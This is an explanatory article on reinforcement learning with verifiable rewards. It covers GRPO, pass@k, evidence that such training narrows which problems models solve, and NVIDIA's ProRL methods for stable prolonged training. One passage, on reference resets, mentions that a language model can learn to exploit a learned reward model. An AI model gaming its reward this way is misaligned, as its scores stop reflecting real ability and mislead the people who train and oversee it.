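# Whether prolonged reinforcement learning lets a language model solve problems it never solved before

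## Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and the finding that it narrows what a model can solve

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model attempts a mathematics question or a programming task, the program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests, and training then makes responses like the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to write or grade the reasoning that leads to the answer. Developers apply RLVR to a model that has already learned from a very large body of text, and often from worked examples too. Researchers call this starting model the "base model", even when it has already been fine-tuned.

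Large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is used to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It has greatly raised scores in mathematics and programming, but how it changes a model is less clear. Reinforcement learning in the game of Go produced strategies that no human had taught the program, and many researchers expected the same of language models. But the training may only make a model produce reliably what it could already produce occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) presented evidence for this second possibility. It also reported that, with enough attempts at each problem, models solved fewer problems after RLVR than before it. NVIDIA later offered its ProRL runs, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter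 model for thousands of steps, as contrary evidence.

### From a prompt to a weight update

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses this variation by sampling a group of complete responses, called rollouts, for each training prompt. A checker gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training aims to maximise the average reward over the prompts and the model's possible responses to them.

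A reward on its own is a poor guide. A correct answer to a question that the model usually gets wrong carries more information than a correct answer to an easy one, so the algorithm needs a baseline against which to measure each reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, trains another network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced the extra network with a simple average. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others from the same prompt:

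$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\hat{A}_i$ is its advantage. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage because the checker scores only the final answer.

Take a group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. The correct rollout therefore has an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct rollout, including any clumsy or irrelevant steps in it, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator gives 1.5 and −0.5 instead, with the same effect.)

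The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions on which nearly all rollouts agree. In a group of 64 rollouts, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, a single success would have an advantage of about 7.9, so rare successes have a large effect on the model when they occur. But if all the rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, and both the numerator of each advantage and the standard deviation are zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant to keep the division stable, so the advantages are zero rather than undefined. The prompt's rewards then have no effect on the model. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight rollouts contains a success less than 1% of the time.

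The advantages then enter the objective that the optimiser maximises. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes the amount

$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

GRPO averages these amounts over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group, and finally over the prompts. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current model gives to token $t$ of that rollout, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it produced the rollout. The ratio is 1 before any update. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the objective for a token in the correct rollout rises with the ratio until the ratio reaches 1.2 and is flat beyond that, so raising the token's probability further gains nothing on this batch. For a token in a wrong rollout, the objective rises as the ratio falls to 0.8 and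 is flat below that. These limits are useful because the rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model, and a large update based on them can make the model much worse. The limits take effect only if the optimiser takes several steps on the same batch. *DeepSeekMath* took one step per batch, which leaves the ratio at 1.

The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a frozen copy, the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Many training libraries average the objective differently from the original paper. *PrAg-PO* (2026) gives the common version, which averages over all the tokens in the group at once, so a token in a long response counts as much as a token in a short one.

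### Counting solved problems with pass@k

Single-attempt accuracy cannot distinguish between the two readings of what RLVR does, because it rises sharply both when a model goes from solving a problem one time in fifty to nine times in ten and when it learns to solve a problem it could never solve before. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

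The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers and look for a correct one, but the result varies a good deal from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number of answers, n, counted the c correct ones, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers from the n that contain only wrong answers. With the four rollouts from the earlier example, n is 4 and c is 1. For k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 0.5. A simpler method uses the observed success rate of 0.25 to compute $1-(1-0.25)^2\approx0.44$. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased, and its estimates are too low on average.

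A model's coverage is the set of problems it solves at least once within a given number of attempts, called the sampling budget. Coverage can fall while accuracy rises. In an invented example with ten problems, the starting model solves five with probability 0.3 per attempt, four with probability 0.02, and one never. After training, the model solves the first five and one of the four hard ones with probability 0.9 per attempt, and never solves the other four.

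| Attempts per problem (k) | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 54.0% |
| 8 | 53.1% | 60.0% |
| 16 | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 89.8% | 60.0% |

Pass@1 is the average success rate, and the trained model scores much higher on it. At k = 256, a success rate of 0.02 is nearly as good as one of 0.9, so the score is roughly a count of the problems the model has any real chance of solving. Three problems are now solved only by the starting model, and this set is called shrinkage. Expansion is the set that only the trained model solves, which is empty here. Narrowing is the resulting fall in coverage. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) plots a similar invented case with three problems, where success rates averaging 13% overtake rates averaging 53% at about 20 attempts.

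*DeepSeekMath* had already reported a hint of this in real models. On two mathematics benchmarks, reinforcement learning improved its 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy when the final answer was a majority vote over K samples, but did not improve pass@K. The paper attributed this to training making correct answers more common among the responses the model already gave, without improving its fundamental capabilities. It suggested that the training set-up might also be responsible, because it reused questions from an earlier stage of fine-tuning and used a simple method to sample rollouts.

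### How Yue and colleagues made the comparison

The earlier result covered one fine-tuned model, while Yue and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compared a range of models with their RLVR-trained counterparts, many of which other groups had already released. For mathematics they used LLaMA-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained counterparts came mainly from SimpleRLZoo, a project that applied GRPO directly to pretrained models, rewarding only correctness. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models with strong results on AIME24, the 30 problems from a 2024 American competition for school students. The other mathematics benchmarks were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad and AMC23.

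For programming, the team evaluated DeepCoder-14B and CodeR1-Zero, which its developers had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. Both started from fine-tuned models, because this kind of training tends to be unstable for code when it starts from a purely pretrained model. For visual reasoning, the team itself trained a Qwen2.5 vision model on geometry problems and tested it on questions that were not multiple-choice.

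Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and used the same sampling settings, with a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 (which excludes the least likely tokens at each step) and, for mathematics, a limit of 16,384 tokens per response. Without worked examples, the starting models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical text, so part of the improvement at k = 1 after training probably reflects more coherent, better formatted answers. This problem matters less at large k, because one well-formed correct answer among the k samples is enough.

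Sampling both models at the same temperature, 0.6, might put the trained model at a disadvantage, because RLVR makes a model's outputs less varied. A higher temperature makes them more varied, and Chen and colleagues found that this helps when k is large. One of their models did best at 0.2 for a single attempt and at 0.8 for a hundred. To check whether temperature explained the narrowing, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the starting model's, which took a temperature of 0.9 on AMC23. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but still fell short of the starting model's, so lost variety explains only part of the narrowing.

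A statistical weakness is harder to remove. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that the pass@k estimator requires independent samples and that n, the number of samples per problem, must be reasonably large relative to k. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k on each curve, usually 128 for the bigger benchmarks and 1,024 for AIME24 and AMC23. At the largest k, the formula therefore does no averaging, and each problem scores 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise. On AIME24, one correct sample on an otherwise unsolved problem raises the score by 3.3 points. This makes the right-hand end of each curve, where the starting models lead, the noisiest part.

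### The crossing curves

In the mathematics comparisons, the curves crossed as in the invented example. The trained models led at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. The clearest gap was on Minerva, where the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO led their starting models by nearly 30% on AIME24 at k = 1 but lost that lead as k grew. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in code and visual reasoning. They also tested Magistral-Medium, a larger commercial model trained purely by reinforcement learning. It solved about seven more AIME24 problems than its starting model at k = 1, but the difference shrank steadily as k grew.

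An average over a benchmark could hide many problems gained and many lost, so the team also compared which problems each model solved. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B and its SimpleRLZoo version:

| Share of problems solved by | AIME24 (k = 1,024) | MATH500 (k = 128) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 63.3% | 92.4% |
| Starting model only (shrinkage) | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Trained model only (expansion) | 0.0% | 1.0% |
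| Neither model | 23.3% | 3.0% |

On AIME24, the trained model solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that the starting model solved. The paper also lists individual results for part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. There, the starting model solved four problems that the trained model did not, and the trained model solved one that the starting model did not. The problems the trained model solved were therefore nearly a subset of those the starting model solved.

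The absolute numbers are small. Shrinkage on AIME24 amounts to four problems. On MATH500 the trained model alone solved about five, and Yue and colleagues report that the starting model solved all five when they raised its budget to 1,024 samples. They did not raise the trained model's budget on the roughly 18 problems that only the starting model had solved. The extra samples do show how much "unsolved" depends on the budget. Yue and colleagues give another example on their project page, involving AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained with reinforcement learning. Its developers had reported that it solved four AIME24 problems that its starting model did not, with 64 samples each. With more sampling, the starting model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120.

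The team's own controlled runs support a weaker claim than the crossing curves do, namely that training more than doubled single-attempt accuracy and left coverage about the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-level problems with six different algorithms, without a KL penalty (a test run with one did much worse at k = 128). On 821 held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, while pass@256 was 69.1% for the starting model and between 67.0% and 69.7% for the trained models. On MATH500, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the starting model at k = 256. One algorithm, Reinforce++, finished ahead on all three problem sets, by about half a point each time. Differences that small amount to a handful of problems and could be noise in either direction. The starting model therefore does not always solve more problems at a large budget, though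 coverage did fall as one of these runs went on.

### Lucky guesses and familiar reasoning

A model can reach a correct final answer without correct reasoning, and this becomes more likely as it makes more attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the answer to any given problem. If starting models guess more widely than trained ones, their lead at large k could be very weak evidence that they can solve more problems.

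Yue and colleagues checked in several ways whether guessing explained their result. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where guesses almost never pass the full set of tests. For AIME24, they asked the starting model to answer immediately without reasoning and removed the problems it got right occasionally but less than about 5% of the time. The trend was similar on the remaining 18 of 30 problems. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems; the starting model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them and the trained model for 23. On the filtered AIME24 set, the starting model had seven. The team set one aside as ambiguous and found valid reasoning for five of the other six, compared with four of six for the trained model. This is good evidence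 that starting models can reason their way to hard answers, but weak evidence about which model can solve more problems, since the difference between five and four is negligible.

The team's boldest claim is that the reasoning in trained models was already present in their starting models. For this they used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_m(Y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_m(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

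Here $x$ is the problem, $Y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $m$ is the model that scores it. The team picked two AIME24 problems at random and sampled 16 responses to each from the starting model and 16 from the trained one. When scored by the starting model, the trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the starting model's own responses, so they looked like responses the starting model was especially likely to write. On ten problems, the perplexity of the trained model's responses fell further during training, which means that training had concentrated the model on text the starting model was already likely to write.

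Two problems are too few to support a claim about all reasoning paths. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can hide one unlikely but important step. If a response of 1,000 tokens depends on a single token to which the starting model gives a probability of one in a thousand, that token raises the perplexity by only about 0.7% but makes the whole response a thousand times less likely. The test shows that trained models write in a style their starting models were already likely to produce, but it cannot rule out that a response in that style contains a decisive step the starting model would rarely take.

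The way training works suggests why coverage might stall or shrink. GRPO and similar algorithms learn only from responses that the model itself samples. Yue and colleagues argue that there are so many possible texts that useful exploration depends on what the model learned in pretraining, and that responses far from what it learned are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. On their project page, they estimate roughly that, given millions of samples, reinforcement learning might find an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000, but is unlikely to find one with a probability of one in ten billion. Every update that makes a rewarded response more likely also makes the alternatives less likely, and some of those may have been the model's only way to solve a harder problem.

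These results do not prove that reinforcement learning must stay within the starting model's limits, and the team did not claim that they do. They left to future work whether scaling up RLVR can eventually take a model past those limits, and on the project page they did not rule out a different outcome with larger models and more training data. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, which named the paper a runner-up for best paper, Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to "current RLVR in the open-source community" and listed more computation and more varied training problems among the possible remedies. The longest run they report in their experiments on training length stopped at 450 steps.

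## How a prolonged training run is kept stable

Reinforcement learning runs on language models often go wrong after a few hundred steps. The model's responses become repetitive, and its scores stop improving and sometimes drop sharply. NVIDIA's method for training much longer, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), combines several measures to prevent this. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, July 2025), an NVIDIA technical report, describes each measure and reports tests of most of them. The training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long chains of reasoning by imitating the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

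### Entropy collapse

The entropy of a model's output measures how widely it spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17, and the model will write almost the same thing every time.

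Entropy usually falls during RLVR. Entropy collapse is an early and steep fall that leaves nearly all the probability on a few tokens. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports such a collapse in initial runs with GRPO, the group-based algorithm that NVIDIA also used. For some prompts, the sampled responses became nearly identical. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. A model mostly samples tokens it already favours, and raising their probability when they are rewarded lowers the probability of the alternatives.

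The collapse is especially harmful to GRPO because the algorithm learns only from differences in reward within a group of rollouts. If the model solves a problem half the time, a group of 16 independent rollouts will almost certainly contain both successes and failures. If the success rate is 1% or 99%, only about 15% of groups will. Once the model gives essentially one response to a prompt, all 16 rollouts receive the same reward and it learns nothing from them, even if that response is wrong. A model that has settled on a bad approach to a problem therefore has no successes to learn from.

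### Temperature and clipping

The simplest way to get more varied rollouts is to raise the sampling temperature. If a token has a probability of 10% and its only alternative has 90%, it is sampled about 14% of the time at a temperature of 1.2 and only 2.5% of the time at 0.6. Liu and colleagues trained at 1.2. When they tried 0.6 at the beginning of training, rewards started higher, but the run soon became unstable and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell. At 1.2, rewards started lower, rose steadily and ended higher. The higher temperature also gave better results when they repeated the comparison late in training, although a strong model might be expected to gain more at that stage from refining what it already does well. They caution that these results may not carry over to other models.

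However, a higher temperature only delayed the collapse in entropy, which started higher but still declined throughout training. The temperature is a fixed adjustment to the model's probabilities, while each update can make those probabilities more extreme.

The team therefore also changed how far an update can raise a token's probability. Clipping in GRPO usually limits the increase to 20%. *DAPO* points out that this restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, but a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The ByteDance team found that the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Its remedy, "clip-higher", raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

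Liu and colleagues raised the upper limit further, to 40% ($\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.4$ in the GRPO objective), and left the lower limit at 20% ($\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2$). If every batch raised a token's probability by the maximum allowed, a token would need 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5 under the ordinary 20% limit and 12 under the 40% limit. The limits matter in this set-up because the optimiser takes four steps on each batch of rollouts.

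In NVIDIA's tests, an upper limit of 0.4 preserved more entropy than smaller values and gave the best validation scores. However, higher entropy did not always improve learning. With $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.1 instead of 0.2, updates penalised bad tokens less and entropy stayed higher, but the model learned less well.

### Dynamic sampling

Even with varied rollouts, the model succeeds on every rollout for some prompts and fails on every rollout for others, and these prompts contribute nothing to the update. As the model improves, more prompts become too easy, which leaves fewer useful prompts in each batch and makes the updates noisier. Dynamic sampling, also from *DAPO*, discards prompts whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, and draws new ones until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results.

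Dynamic sampling requires more rollouts because it filters out some prompts. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a study that trained the same starting model as NVIDIA, estimates that the filter removes about half the prompts. At that rate, filling a batch of 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each takes about 8,200 rollouts instead of 4,096. Liu and colleagues found that scores improved faster with dynamic sampling. In the *DAPO* experiments, dynamic sampling raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single technique, while clip-higher raised it from 36% to 38%. The team added its techniques one after another, so the size of each gain depends partly on the order.

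Dynamic sampling and looser clipping are not designed to preserve coverage, and some evidence suggests that they do not. In the controlled comparison by Yue and colleagues, DAPO needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms. The DAPO model solved about 11 fewer of the 821 held-out problems than the ordinary GRPO model when each had 256 attempts per problem. The gap is small, but it gives no reason to think that either technique widens coverage. Dynamic sampling also discards any problem that the model never solves in a group of rollouts, so it does not help the model learn to solve it.

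### The KL penalty

An exact KL penalty would require a sum over every possible response, so training software estimates the divergence from the rollouts, usually token by token. Liu and colleagues give this estimator, usually known as k3:

$$\hat{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}=u-\log u-1,\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

The ratio $u$ is the reference policy's probability of writing the sampled text divided by the current model's. If the two probabilities are equal, $u$ is 1 and the estimate is 0. If the current model has become twice as likely as the reference to write the text, $u$ is 0.5 and the estimate is $0.5+0.693-1=0.193$. The estimate is never negative, and it grows much faster when the current model becomes less likely than the reference to write the text than when it becomes more likely. It is about 94 when the current model is 100 times less likely, and about 3.6 when it is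 100 times as likely.

NVIDIA multiplied the estimate by a coefficient of 0.0001. A token with a ratio of 0.5 therefore adds about 0.00002 to the loss, whereas advantages typically have a magnitude of around 1. The penalty is a very light restraint, even though it pushes towards the reference on every batch while the advantages of different rollouts partly cancel.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the common practice of putting the k3 estimate of the divergence directly into the loss, as GRPO does. The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is wrong. For one token, the true gradient is proportional to $-\log u$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's, and k3 replaces this with $1-u$. The difference is modest at a ratio of 0.5 (0.69 against 0.5) but large at 0.01 (4.6 against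 0.99). So k3 does too little to keep the model close to the reference on text that the model has come to favour much more than the reference does, which is the usual situation when entropy collapses. In experiments on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, training with k3 in the loss was still stable, but a different arrangement with a correct gradient produced better models.

Several groups had dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *DAPO* argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so the penalty is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to models without any fine-tuning. Their own starting model could already reason coherently, so staying near it was useful.

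The team compared four set-ups to test the claim that a light KL penalty helps to preserve entropy. With plain GRPO and no penalty, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. A KL penalty of 0.0001, clip-higher, and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced the collapse to some degree. The team rejected the adaptive bonus, which switches on and off to hold entropy near a target, because the target needs careful tuning. It combined clip-higher with the KL penalty instead. The results support the claim for this starting model, but the test did not measure how many problems the models could solve in many attempts.

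### Resetting the reference

A penalty on distance from a fixed reference policy can hinder a long training run. Liu and colleagues observed that the KL term came to dominate the loss and that updates to the model became smaller. (The size of the loss is an imperfect guide to each term's influence, because the advantages in a group sum to zero and the reward part of the loss can be near zero while its gradient is large.) They therefore replaced the reference policy from time to time with a recent copy of the model. Immediately after each replacement, the two are the same, so every ratio $u$ is 1 and the penalty is 0. The penalty grows again as the model moves away from the new reference.

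The mathematics of an idealised version explains why this frees the model from its starting point. For a given reference, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. If rewards are 0 or 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and can go no further. Suppose $\beta$ is about 0.43, which makes this factor 10, and the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. With a fixed reference, its success rate can rise only to about 1%, however long training lasts. If the reference is then reset to the improved model, the next stage can multiply the odds by 10 again:

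| Stages completed | Highest success rate, fixed reference | Highest success rate, reset after each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 90.9% |

Each stage limits only the distance from the latest reference, so the total distance from the original model can be arbitrarily large after $T$ stages. Starting probabilities still matter because each stage multiplies the odds left by the one before. A response that starts at one in ten billion needs many more stages to become likely than one that starts at one in a thousand. The formula also assumes that training can raise the probability of a correct response even if the model never samples it. Real training cannot do this, so resets remove the pull towards the starting model but do not solve the problem of finding a first success.

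NVIDIA set the coefficient $\beta$ to 0.0001, which makes the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ so large that the formula puts no practical ceiling on the success rate, even with a fixed reference. If the resets helped in these runs, they probably did so by changing the course and speed of training.

In the idealised version, $T$ stages with resets have the same best policy as a single stage with the original reference and a weaker penalty, with coefficient $\beta/T$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a weakening penalty, using rewards from a model of human preferences, which a language model can learn to exploit. Gradually weakening the penalty worked better than leaving it fixed, but resets worked better still. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the model close to the good behaviour it has just found,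 whereas a weak penalty towards the original model does not keep it close to any particular behaviour. The advantage may be smaller in RLVR, where rewards come from an exact checker, which is harder to exploit.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) connects resets directly to coverage, which it defines as the average number of samples a model needs to produce a best possible response. The paper constructs a case in which the starting model needs at most six samples on average. Plain policy-gradient training then raises the average reward at every step, but the probability of the best response falls almost to zero, and recovery takes an exponentially large number of steps. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this, because the penalty must be weak to allow enough improvement, and a weak penalty pulls the model back strongly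 only after most of the coverage is lost.

With a single prompt and rewards of only 0 or 1, the average reward equals the probability of a correct response, so one cannot rise while the other falls. Their case therefore needs partial rewards, which can make a response that earns most of the credit more likely at the expense of one that earns all of it. NVIDIA gave partial credit for programs and puzzles, so the same could happen in its runs.

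Huang and colleagues prove that resets avoid the problem if each stage comes close enough to its own best policy. For most prompts, every later model then gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. This limits the loss of coverage but does not guarantee that training will add any. The proof that a practical algorithm can meet the condition assumes a simplified model with fixed internal features and a penalty coefficient at least as large as the largest reward. NVIDIA's coefficient was thousands of times smaller, so the theorem does not cover the ProRL runs, though it suggests why resets might help.

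When Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA extended the first run without changes, scores on Codeforces programming problems suddenly dropped. At other times, progress stopped and the KL divergence jumped. A hard reset of the reference model restored progress. However, the team also reinitialised the optimiser at the same time, which erased the running averages of past gradients used to set the size and direction of each step. Their results therefore don't separate the effect of the new reference model from that of the fresh optimiser.

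### Eight runs on 136,000 problems

The training data covered five domains:

| Domain | Problems | Source | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | DeepScaleR | 0 or 1 |
| Programming | 24,000 | Eurus-2-RL | Share of tests passed |
| Science and technology | 25,000 | SCP-116K | 0 or 1 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | Reasoning Gym | Partial credit |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | Llama-Nemotron | Partial credit |

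Reasoning Gym is a library of about 100 kinds of generated puzzle with automatic checkers, and NVIDIA used 96 of them. The science problems came from a noisy collection of 274,000. Liu and colleagues kept a problem only if its original source included a solution and GPT-4o judged that DeepSeek-R1 had reached the same answer, which removed problems that DeepSeek-R1 could not solve. Partial credit gives the algorithm something to learn from when no rollout fully succeeds, because sixteen programs that all fail can still pass different numbers of tests, and their advantages are then not zero.

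The team trained in eight consecutive runs and monitored the KL divergence, entropy, response length and validation scores to decide when to intervene. Each batch had 256 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt, and the learning rate was constant at 0.000002.

1. Run 1 used every domain except instruction following and limited the context to about 8,000 tokens. Responses first became shorter to fit, then grew longer as scores improved. Towards the end, training became unstable and scores fell.
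2. Run 2 began with a hard reset and otherwise kept the same settings. Scores rose again although responses stayed about the same length.
3. Run 3 added the instruction-following data. It ended when responses suddenly became much longer, mainly because the model repeated its answer and failed to stop.
4. Runs 4 and 5 penalised responses that did not end properly. Responses became somewhat shorter, and progress eventually levelled off.
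5. Runs 6 and 7 doubled the number of rollouts per prompt to 32 and included two hard resets. Both response length and scores increased. (*BroRL* (2025), a later project, took the number of rollouts to 512.)
6. Run 8 doubled the context to 16,000 tokens and went back to 16 rollouts. The model adapted quickly. It improved slightly on hard mathematics and more in other domains.

The run took about 16,000 GPU hours on 32 NVIDIA H100 processors, or roughly three weeks of continuous training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives its length as about 2,000 steps, while He and colleagues count 2,450. At four optimiser updates per step, that is between 8,000 and 10,000 updates. The introduction to NVIDIA's report mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", which matches neither the step count nor the update count. The run was long for its time but was soon surpassed.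 *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes a recipe that remained stable past 100,000 GPU hours.

The eight runs are better evidence that a team can keep such training going than of which measure kept it stable, because several of the restarts also changed the data, the rewards, the number of rollouts or the context length. People also chose when to restart by looking at validation scores. The validation set contained parts of the benchmarks on which NVIDIA later evaluated the model, including AIME 2024, Codeforces and a graph-colouring puzzle. Timing the restarts by those scores could make the final results on the same benchmarks a little better than they would be on new problems.

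### What ProRL v2 changed

NVIDIA then continued training from the first released model, ProRL v1, for about 1,000 more steps. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, a blog post from August 2025, describes the result, ProRL v2. Clip-higher, dynamic sampling, the KL penalty and the resets all remained, but most of them took a different form:

| Setting | July 2025 report | ProRL v2 |
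|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Compared and scaled within each group | Compared within each group, scaled over the whole batch |
| Clipping bounds | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.28 |
| KL estimator | k3 | k2 |
| Control of length | Penalty for responses that do not end properly | Scheduled penalty on long responses |
| Context during training | 8,000 tokens, then 16,000 | 8,000 tokens |
| Timing of resets | When scores fell or levelled off | Every 200 to 500 steps, or after a KL spike or stalled scores |
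| Optimiser at a reset | Reinitialised | Kept |

The new advantage calculation, taken from REINFORCE++, subtracts the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch rather than of the group. This makes updates steadier but gives less weight to rare successes, such as a first solution to a hard problem. In GRPO, a single success among 16 rollouts has an advantage of about 3.9. If the batch's standard deviation were 0.4, the same success would have an advantage of about 2.3.

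The k2 estimator is $\tfrac12(\log u)^2$. It gives 0 at a ratio of 1, as k3 does, and 0.240 at a ratio of 0.5, where k3 gives 0.193. Its main advantage, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves, is that its gradient is correct on average if the rollouts come from the current version of the model. The later updates on each batch use rollouts from a slightly older version, so the gradient is no longer exact, but the error is generally smaller than with k3. NVIDIA also limited $\log u$ to between −10 and 10 so that no single token could produce an enormous penalty.

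The length penalty adds a bonus to the reward. The bonus follows a cosine curve, falling from its highest value for a very short response to its lowest for one that fills the context. NVIDIA switched the penalty on and off, for example 100 updates on and 500 off, so that the model would learn to be brief without getting stuck at one length.

Liu and colleagues describe reinitialising the optimiser as part of the hard reset, while NVIDIA writes that in v2 the "optimizer state is not cleared". Training continued to improve under both procedures, so a fresh optimiser is probably not essential to a reset. It may still have helped in the earlier runs, where a reset often followed a sudden drop in scores, because the optimiser's running averages would have included gradients from that period.

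### A fixed penalty that reduced coverage

The case for the KL penalty appears to conflict with a result from Yue and colleagues. When they added one to GRPO, single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. NVIDIA, by contrast, credits the penalty with keeping the model's outputs varied. The experiments differed in many ways, however, and He and colleagues add a third case with no penalty at all:

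| | Liu and colleagues | Yue and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| KL coefficient | 0.0001 | 0.001 | No penalty |
| Reference | Reset several times | Original model throughout | None |
| Training problems | 136,000 in five domains | 2,000 in mathematics | 17,000 in mathematics |
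| Rollouts per prompt | 16 or 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Rollout temperature | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| What the team measured | Entropy and validation scores | Pass@1 and pass@128 | Entropy and pass@1 |

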